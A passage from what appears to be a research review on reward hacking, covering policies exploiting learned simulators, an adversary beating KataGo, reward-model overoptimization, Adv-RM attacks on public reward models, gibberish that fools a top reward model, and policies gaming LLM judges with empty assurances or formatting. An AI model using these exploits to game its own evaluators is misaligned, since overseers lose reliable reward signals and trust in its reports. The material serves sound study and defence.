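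They tested the method on 12 combinations of simulated robot and dataset, using a scale on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. It outscored MBPO, the unpenalised method it builds on, in 11 of the 12. A two-legged "half-cheetah" trained on a mixture of expert and weaker recordings scored 63 with the penalty and 10 without it, although the penalised scores had a standard deviation of 38 across six runs. The exception was a one-legged hopper trained on the same kind of data, which scored 24 with the penalty, 56 without it, and 112 when it simply imitated the recordings.

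Two other tasks required behaviour that the recordings didn't contain. In one, a four-legged robot had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle from recordings of it running straight ahead. Its return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best recorded run would have earned 2,312. The penalty therefore doesn't just keep the policy close to its data. These comparisons show that the penalty usually helps, but not that it does so by preventing the policy from exploiting the simulator.

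### Failure in a perfect simulator

If errors in the simulator caused the trouble, a perfect simulator should remove it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics of each task and keeping everything else the same. With no uncertainty left, the uncertainty penalties fell to zero, so one experiment covered every method that relies on such a penalty.

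With the true dynamics in place of the learned simulator, scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine tasks. Results on the other four ranged from a 1% gain to a 31% loss. A two-legged walker's scores fell from between 88 and 115, depending on the dataset, to between 7 and 8. The hopper's score with expert data fell from 113 to 6.

The short rollouts caused this. To keep prediction errors from building up, these methods simulate only a few steps from a recorded state and use a value function to estimate the reward that would follow. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves the estimate at s toward r + γ · V(s′), where V(s′) is the current estimate at s′. But some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. Training uses the estimates at these *edge-of-reach* states to compute targets but never corrects them.

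Suppose an edge state is really worth 10, but the network happens to estimate its value at 50. The estimate for the state before it rises toward 50, and the policy shifts toward the edge state. Because one network supplies all the estimates, raising one tends to raise those of neighbouring states, including the edge state, and the cycle repeats. In the walker task, estimated values passed ten billion. Exaggerated rewards from the learned simulator can't explain this, because they averaged 3.96 per step, the same as in reality, and would have had to be around 100 million to produce such values.

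Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a small world where a point moves across a plane with exactly correct dynamics. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to steer toward places where it had never received feedback, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge states. It ended up heading for an arbitrary point on the edge regardless of the reward. When the experimenters inserted correct values at the edge states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

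This policy did steer toward a region that its evaluator had never learned to evaluate, but the evaluator was the value function. Its uncertainty there was also detectable. When Sims and colleagues trained an ensemble of value networks, the networks disagreed much more about edge states than about other states. When they used the ensemble's lowest estimate as the training target, scores ranged from 76 to 109 across all nine tasks with the true dynamics.

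Their result suggests that MOPO may also have succeeded because its penalty happened to correct the value function. States far from the recordings tend to be both hard to simulate and near the edge of reach, and the penalty correlated with disagreement among value networks at 0.27 to 0.49 in three tasks. Sims and colleagues caution that simulators for these benchmarks are very accurate, so simulator errors may matter more elsewhere. Edge states also can't explain the fireballs, because Ha and Schmidhuber counted survival over whole simulated games and used no value function.

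### Robot arms trained on generated video

Recent robotics research provides other cases without a value function. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains robot-arm policies in a simulator that generates video. The simulator predicts the next frames from recent frames and the policy's next movements, and another network judges whether the predicted frames show success. In one example, the generated video shows the gripper picking up an object that the real gripper misses. The training algorithm is GRPO, so a false success directly reinforces the movements that led to it.

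Jiang and colleagues shorten the chain of predictions by starting some attempts just before a critical moment, especially one where the current policy fails. They also retrain the simulator partway through on 1,000 new recordings of the improved policy, whose behaviour has drifted from the original data. On a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, their method raised the success rate of a policy that started from very few demonstrations from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains its simulator once, reached 50.9% with the same number of recordings, and its policy didn't improve on the longest tasks. Jiang and colleagues also use a better video generator, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from preventing exploitation. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate network that scores each simulated attempt for signs of unreliable video, and training takes that score into account.

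Strong optimisation against a frozen simulator can also produce plans that work in the actual environment. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) trains a planner to revise a sequence of actions repeatedly. At each revision, the planner receives the predicted outcome and its gradient, which describes how the outcome would change with a small change to each action. A planner could use such direct information about the evaluator to exploit its errors, but in a task that requires finding the doorway between two rooms, this planner's plans succeeded in 94–100% of trials in the actual environment. One likely reason is that Sommer and Schilling restrict every action to a range close to the recorded ones, which keeps the simulated path where the simulator has data.

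### Repairing the uncertain transitions

Penalties and limits on actions keep the policy away from parts of the simulator that may be wrong. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to correct those parts with human judgement. People view two short simulated sequences and choose the more realistic one. Almost anyone can see that an object shouldn't pass through a wall, even though few people can demonstrate expert control of a robot.

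It learns from the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, except that a sequence's score is now the logarithm of the probability the simulator assigns to it:

P(first preferred) = σ(log p(first) − log p(second)).

Each answer therefore changes the simulator's predictions directly, so the wording of the question matters. In a maze, one simulated path might reach the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a legal path takes seven. An annotator who judges task success may prefer the three-step path and so reinforce the simulator's error.

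Most pairs of sequences would only confirm what the simulator already predicts well. RENEW therefore trains an ensemble of three simulators and draws the starting points for its questions in proportion to how much the three disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points were spread evenly. The advantage was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes, 94.9% against 93.2%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 answers to evenly spread questions made the simulator slightly worse, while targeted questions cut its error by about a third.

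In these tests, a program that knew the true dynamics answered the questions in place of human annotators, without the mistakes they would make. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the simulator's errors and uncertainty, but didn't test whether a newly trained policy could still exploit the remaining errors. Questions chosen where the three simulators disagree will also seldom reveal errors that all three share. Preferences are also an inefficient source of information about dynamics. A simulator trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded transitions.

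*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide which new experience to collect. It derives warning signs from the simulator's components and turns them into curiosity rewards, which are higher where the simulator is likely to be wrong. With as few as 50 recordings from a new task, this method adapted a simulator to an environment it had never modelled. Seeking the simulator's uncertainty is useful here because the real environment supplies the correct answer.

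### Training an adversary against KataGo

Exploitation was an unwanted side effect in the simulator experiments, but in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a policy to exploit another network. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from any position, and the program uses both to search possible continuations before it plays. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

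The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights and played many games against copies of KataGo that didn't learn. Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won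 all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo's network misjudges and that ordinary play rarely produces. It loses to amateur players, so its wins don't come from being good at Go.

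KataGo was confident but wrong in this region. For most of a typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swung widely before settling, but by then KataGo could usually no longer save the ring. A monitor for low confidence would have had little or no time to act.

One network's estimate can't show whether other networks would have disagreed. The evidence from other programs isn't encouraging, because separately trained networks can evidently share a blind spot. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search still modeled their replies as KataGo's. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help, and won more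 than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used the method against several more programs.

### What the adversary had that an ordinary policy lacks

The Go experiments show that a policy can learn, through trial and error, to reach a region where another network is confidently wrong. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary training on a reward, because the adversary's own evaluator was the rules of Go, which scored every game correctly, so its proxy reward and true reward were the same. The mistakes of KataGo's network helped the adversary by leading KataGo to play badly, and the adversary was never rewarded for getting a high score from that network.

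The adversary also had help that a policy in ordinary training doesn't get. It could query the victim's network while choosing a move, and the schedule of gradually stronger opponents gave it wins to learn from when it would otherwise have lost nearly every game. A language model in training usually receives only a score for each finished answer, and is often trained with a KL penalty. Researchers can give a policy similar advantages when they deliberately search for a reward model's errors, but finding errors this way doesn't show that normal training would find them.

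The simulator experiments are closer to ordinary training, since their policies simply maximised predicted return. But a policy's actions in a simulator determine the evaluator's next inputs, often for hundreds of steps, and a small error can grow at each step. Errors have no comparable chance to build up when a reward model scores a single answer.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell almost to zero. After more training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with a 4,096-position search, still by capturing rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

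Their second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that programs like KataGo use. Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's search per move | Attack's win rate |
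|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Finding the two-stone trick took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. Against the program from the arms race, the final adversary used 26% as much training compute as the defender, and the separately trained adversary used less than 5%. The defences did make attacks harder, particularly when the defender searched more deeply. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move.

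KataGo needed relatively little compute to learn to resist a known, unchanging attack. In the arms race, it soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, and finding the new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. But this training gave little protection against other attacks. KataGo could lose again to a slightly different ring, even though the successive rings looked much alike to a human player and were equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that even with many training examples, the networks failed to learn a general concept of a ring, something amateurs pick up easily.

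## Experiments with reward models

Measuring how far a policy overoptimizes a reward model requires tracking the true reward through many training runs. For a chatbot's answers, this would take a huge number of human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The gold model came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from up to 90,000 pairs of answers, in which the answer with the higher gold score was marked as preferred. A policy then optimised a proxy's score through best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and the gold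 model scored the results. This design measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it can't detect the gold model's own errors about what people want.

### How the proxy and gold scores diverge

Both scores rose at first. With further optimisation the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting version:

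best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains erode. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

According to the formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. But the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at n = 50, losing the whole gain would take about 340,000 candidates per prompt.

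Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as it took to reach the peak would therefore lose all its gains in gold score.

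Larger reward models delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, but β fell as size increased, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though reward models of every size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve it.

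Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If exploiting a reward model took skill or knowledge of the evaluator, the larger policy should have exploited it more. However, two policy sizes are weak evidence, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Their curves may not hold for policies that can.

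In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the gold score falls

The optimizer's curse explains only part of the divergence. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score.

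Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to out-of-distribution outputs, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. They optimized each policy against a single proxy and didn't measure how uncertain that proxy was about the policy's final outputs.

The curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Policies can evidently overoptimize without receiving a reward model's score.

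More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could deliver. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. They also prove a limit on the gain in true reward for a policy whose KL divergence is at most K:

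gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof assumes that true rewards are normally distributed with spread σ. The share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt is p. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit stops rising, so moving the policy further increases the risk from the proxy's errors without raising the limit on its true reward. Aouad and colleagues tested this with best-of-n and with a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-penalised optimum, but they didn't train a policy.

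### Do policies move to where reward models disagree?

Measuring disagreement requires more than one reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. On data similar to their training data, the 25 models for a given task and size had similar accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

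When two reward models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 answers, they selected different answers more than half the time on two of the tasks. The model that selected an answer also scored it higher than the other models did. Models that shared its pretraining gave scores closer to its inflated score, while models with different pretraining gave much lower ones. Larger reward models showed the same gap.

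Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. Pairs with different pretraining agreed less than pairs with the same pretraining.

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training moves a policy toward outputs on which evaluators disagree. One weakness is that a policy's five summaries may become more alike during training, so reward models could rank them differently because of trivial details. The scores in the best-of-n experiment don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

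Neither result requires the policy to detect disagreement, since selection alone favours answers that the policy's own reward model overrates and others don't. In training, the policy received only its own reward model's score. Reward models also disagree to some extent before a policy is optimised against them. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten scoring heads to one frozen language model and trained them on the same data, and they still disagreed about pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

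### Errors that every reward model shares

If policies exploited only the mistakes of individual reward models, training against a varied group of them should prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models with different pretraining into an ensemble, and this did make reward hacking rarer. But they also found five habits that the ensemble encouraged because all its members rewarded them:

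| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Longest passage copied from the post doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Summaries became much shorter |
| Factual news summaries | Far fewer summaries contained numbers |

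Some of these habits were weakly present in the preference data. People preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both. The lists are harder to explain because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. In the factual task, the reward models scored whether the source article supported the summary, and a summary that makes very few claims is unlikely to contradict the article.

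In these cases the policy gained reward without raising much disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where small differences between models change which answer scores higher. Far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data also missed some of the reward hacking. Using PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those data, to compare the answers revealed what the larger reward model had missed.

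Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the evaluators share. If an answer were worse by some amount and every evaluator overrated it by that much more, the scores and the disagreement between them would stay the same. This is close to Everitt and colleagues' mirror-world argument, applied to a panel of evaluators.

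They also work out what disagreement does measure. Suppose each of J evaluators makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement, as a variance = Var(u)·(J − 1)/J.

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second line. If five evaluators have Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2, their average has an error variance of 1.04 and their disagreement is 0.16. If five others have no shared error and Var(u) = 1, their average has an error variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. The first group disagrees one fifth as much as the second, even though its average has about five times the error variance.

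In a small test with real models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that averaging four evaluators reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones. They measured errors against another model's scores. Noise in those scores can't be distinguished from an error shared by all four evaluators, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5.

### Training a policy to seek disagreement

Training can also reward disagreement directly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced a method called Adv-RM, which trains a policy to find answers that a target reward model overrates. They start from a constrained goal:

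maximise the disagreement between reward models, subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x).

R₁ is the target's score, and T(x) is the average score that the target gives the starting policy's answers to prompt x. With two reward models, the disagreement is proportional to |R₁ − R₂|. This goal has a flaw, because both models may consider an answer excellent and disagree only about how excellent it is. Bukharin and colleagues therefore train the policy on a different reward:

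R₁ − λ·R₂ if R₁ > T(x), and R₁ − C otherwise.

The constant C makes any answer below the threshold score worse than any answer above it. The policy first learns to clear the threshold, and then to lower the second model's score while staying above the threshold. In the experiments λ was between 8 and 12, so lowering R₂ by one point increased the reward as much as raising R₁ by 8 to 12 points. Training therefore favors only one kind of disagreement, in which the second model rates an answer as terrible and the target rates it as better than average.

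Bukharin and colleagues tested the method in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons used to train two smaller reward models with different random seeds. Under their standard criterion, an attack succeeds if the target model prefers the attacking answer to an ordinary one and the gold model prefers the ordinary one. Two similar answers can meet this criterion by chance. The strict criterion requires the target model to score the attacking answer above the average for the starting policy's answers, and the gold model to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

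For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy on the target's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. They also tried TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. The table gives success rates for training prompts and then for test prompts:

| Method | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, run too long | 8.3%, 7.6% | 2.9%, 1.3% |
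| TextFooler | 9.6%, 18.8% | 0%, 0% |
| Adv-RM | 99.3%, 100% | 92.9%, 100% |

The overtrained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM had an extra advantage in this comparison because Bukharin and colleagues generated four attacks per prompt and kept the one with the highest disagreement, but the difference is too large for this to explain most of it. The design of the reward mattered more. The strict success rate was 16% when the two reward models had equal weights, and zero without the threshold.

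A policy can learn to seek disagreement between reward models when its training rewards that disagreement. Ordinary training reached the extreme cases far less often, even when it ran well past its best point. This is compatible with the falling rank correlations that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, since disagreement between reward models can grow without the policy's answers becoming terrible. The Adv-RM policy also had information that an ordinary policy never gets, because every reward it received above the threshold reflected the second model's score.

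### Attacks on public reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people who didn't know which method had produced each answer judged 50 samples per method:

| Target | Adv-RM | Ordinary training, run too long | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
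| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B Nemotron model to answers without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly to the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models, which is expected because the method selects for mistakes that one reward model makes and another doesn't.

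Ordinary overtraining looks more successful here than in the gold experiment, but against two of the three targets it did no better than swapping synonyms. Some of these successes may be close calls on which the human judges and the reward model differed.

Language-model judges recognised the bad answers less reliably than humans did. Human judges counted 83% of the attacks on the 70B model as successful, while DeepSeek-R1 counted 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. The attacks may have fooled the language-model judges too.

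### When disagreement predicts quality

Before the attacks, Bukharin and colleagues checked whether disagreement between their two reward models predicted the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for answers from the starting policy, so disagreement explained about 0.3% of the variation in gold scores. It was −0.70 for answers from the Adv-RM policy, where disagreement explained about half of the variation.

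Part of this contrast comes from how they made the adversarial answers. These answers cover a much wider range of disagreement, and a wider range usually strengthens a correlation. The target's scores were also similar for both sets of answers. Among the adversarial answers, a large disagreement therefore mostly means a low score from the second model, which had learned from gold labels and could often recognise a bad answer. (The paper uses the same symbol for plain disagreement and for R₁ − λ·R₂, which includes the second model's score directly.)

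For ordinary answers, then, disagreement is mostly a poor guide to quality, and penalising it from the start of training may not help much. It becomes informative when it is far above its usual level. But the −0.70 applies to answers that Adv-RM found by seeking disagreement. The sample would leave out answers that both reward models overrate, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge their method can't find.

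### Finding errors from the score alone

A policy can find extreme errors without a second reward model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GRPO using only the target reward model's score, with no KL penalty. Before the reward model scored the policy's text, a fixed rule replaced each token with a different one, so the policy's fluent answers reached the reward model as nonsense.

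The target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts scored 17.5 on average. After training, the scrambled text scored 33.6 under one replacement rule and 43.8 under another, and it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases, respectively. The text consisted of repeated fragments of code, punctuation and words from several languages. Under the first rule, cutting the text from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered its score from above 30 to about 7, so the reward model was responding to the whole sequence rather than to a few particular words.

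Unfamiliar text generally scored poorly. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5. Before training, scrambled text under the second rule averaged −18 and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time. The reward model correctly gave low scores to most gibberish, and reinforcement learning found the rare kinds that the reward model hugely overrated.

This shows that a policy can reach absurd outputs through selection on a single score, with no reward for disagreement and no description of the evaluator. But the replacement rule placed the policy among gibberish from the first step, whereas in ordinary training the policy starts from fluent text and a KL penalty discourages it from moving away. Zhang and colleagues also didn't check how other reward models would score the same gibberish, so it's unclear whether disagreement among them would have exposed it.

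### Retraining on the discovered errors

The answers Adv-RM finds can serve as training data for a better reward model. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an above-average answer from the starting policy and labelled the adversarial one as rejected, without human annotators. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

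Ordinary policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. Their best performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%, even though it was much harder to exploit. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for conventional training.

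Fixing the adversarial cases also delayed reward hacking in ordinary training, which suggests that ordinary policies had been exploiting some of the same weaknesses as Adv-RM, or closely related ones. A simpler method, which trains the reward model to reject answers taken from unrelated prompts, also delayed reward hacking, but by less.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, obtained a similar benefit with different attacks. They trained reward models on answers with misspellings, word swaps chosen to raise the score, and irrelevant inserted sentences. They also trained them with small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. The reward models learned not to score the altered answers above the originals, and policies trained with them showed less reward hacking. Training against one kind of attack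 often gave little protection against others, much as KataGo's defences failed against new versions of the ring attack, but combining several kinds worked better. Tamber and colleagues also point out that Bukharin and colleagues never tested their retrained reward models against standard attacks like these, so Adv-RM's failure after two rounds shows only that those models resist Adv-RM.

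## Experiments with language-model judges as the reward

Developers often prompt a general-purpose language model to judge answers that no program can check. The judge receives the problem and the policy's answer, sometimes with a reference answer, and either writes a verdict or assigns a probability to "Yes". Unlike a reward model, it needs no training on human comparisons.

The policy usually receives only the score. Training can teach the policy to exploit a flaw in the judge only if the policy happens to produce the flawed pattern, the judge accepts it, and the resulting update is large enough to make the pattern more common.

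### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Some judges, even when given the reference answer, accept responses that contain no answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues collected 14 such patterns and measured how often each of seven judges accepted them on 471 mathematics problems. They also measured how often the starting policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced each pattern. They multiplied the two rates to get each pattern's exposure, which they recorded as a prediction before training.

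The original policy almost never produced these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated the doses so that every pattern appeared at every dose. They then ran GRPO 36 times for 300 steps each, including three runs without planted patterns. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty.

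The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two.

Six further runs each planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure (how often the policy produces a pattern times how often the judge accepts it) and one of its two factors would give different predictions about which pattern the policy would exploit. Exposure gave the right prediction in all six. In one run, the policy claimed in 2.1% of its answers that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted 61% of those claims. The policy gave another kind of empty assurance in 0.6% of its answers, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per training step, the exposures come to about 3.3 and 1.4 rewarded answers per step. The policy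 exploited the first pattern, although the judge accepted the second at a higher rate.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. In the 12 main runs, doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation, as expected if exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards. In these runs, it did not begin for any pattern with an exposure below 1.9 rewarded answers per step.

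A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from, but it accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one of three.

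Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first. In six runs, including those in the follow-up experiments, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most answers in a group use one pattern, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can still earn an above-average reward. The policy may therefore move from the flaws it happened to hit often at the start toward those that the judge accepts most reliably.

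### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a GRPO group. An accepted answer exceeds the average reward by 1 − q, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing gives the answer's weight in the update, called its *advantage*:

√(7(1 − q)/8q).

This formula gives the weights mentioned earlier, about 2.5 for a lone accepted answer and 0.54 for each of six.

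An answer that the judge rejects gets a negative weight, so a pattern that the judge accepts with probability f has an average weight of approximately (f − q)/√(8q(1 − q)/7), where q is the share of all answers the judge accepts. With f = 0.6, the same flaw in the judge gives the pattern an average weight of about +0.94 on hard problems where the judge accepts 20% of answers, and about −0.08 on easy problems where it accepts 64%.

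These acceptance rates are close to those in the experiment. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. The policy exploited a planted pattern in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. The two sets of problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

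Zhou found a similar dependence on difficulty in experiments without planted patterns. A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a policy that is usually right can gain little from the judge's errors. Letting the policies reason step by step raised their initial accuracy to between 76% and 88%, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

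### Planted and spontaneous exploitation

The main limitation of the exposure experiments is that fine-tuning planted the patterns in the policy. None of the three runs without planted patterns showed any exploitation within 300 steps. Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original policy contained any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, they would give about 0.03 rewarded answers per step, about 70 times too few for exploitation. The experiments therefore show which available flaw a policy will exploit, but not that ordinary training makes such flaws available. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead builds known biases into the judge and studies how they trigger reward hacking.

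Lyu and colleagues recorded only pass-or-fail verdicts, so they didn't measure whether the judges were unsure. A judge that accepts a bracket on 63% of problems could be unsure every time, or sure on some problems and unsure on others.

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) describes a case of reward hacking that arose in a project that wasn't looking for it. The project included 16 training runs, with four models and four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained on factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge, and GPT-4o was given the correct answers. After about 400 steps, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a fixed sample from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31% of the answers, but only 7% contained the reference answer.

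The policy had begun to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to answers from models that hadn't learned this style, and told it not to change the content. The acceptance rate for those answers rose by 7 to 13 percentage points.

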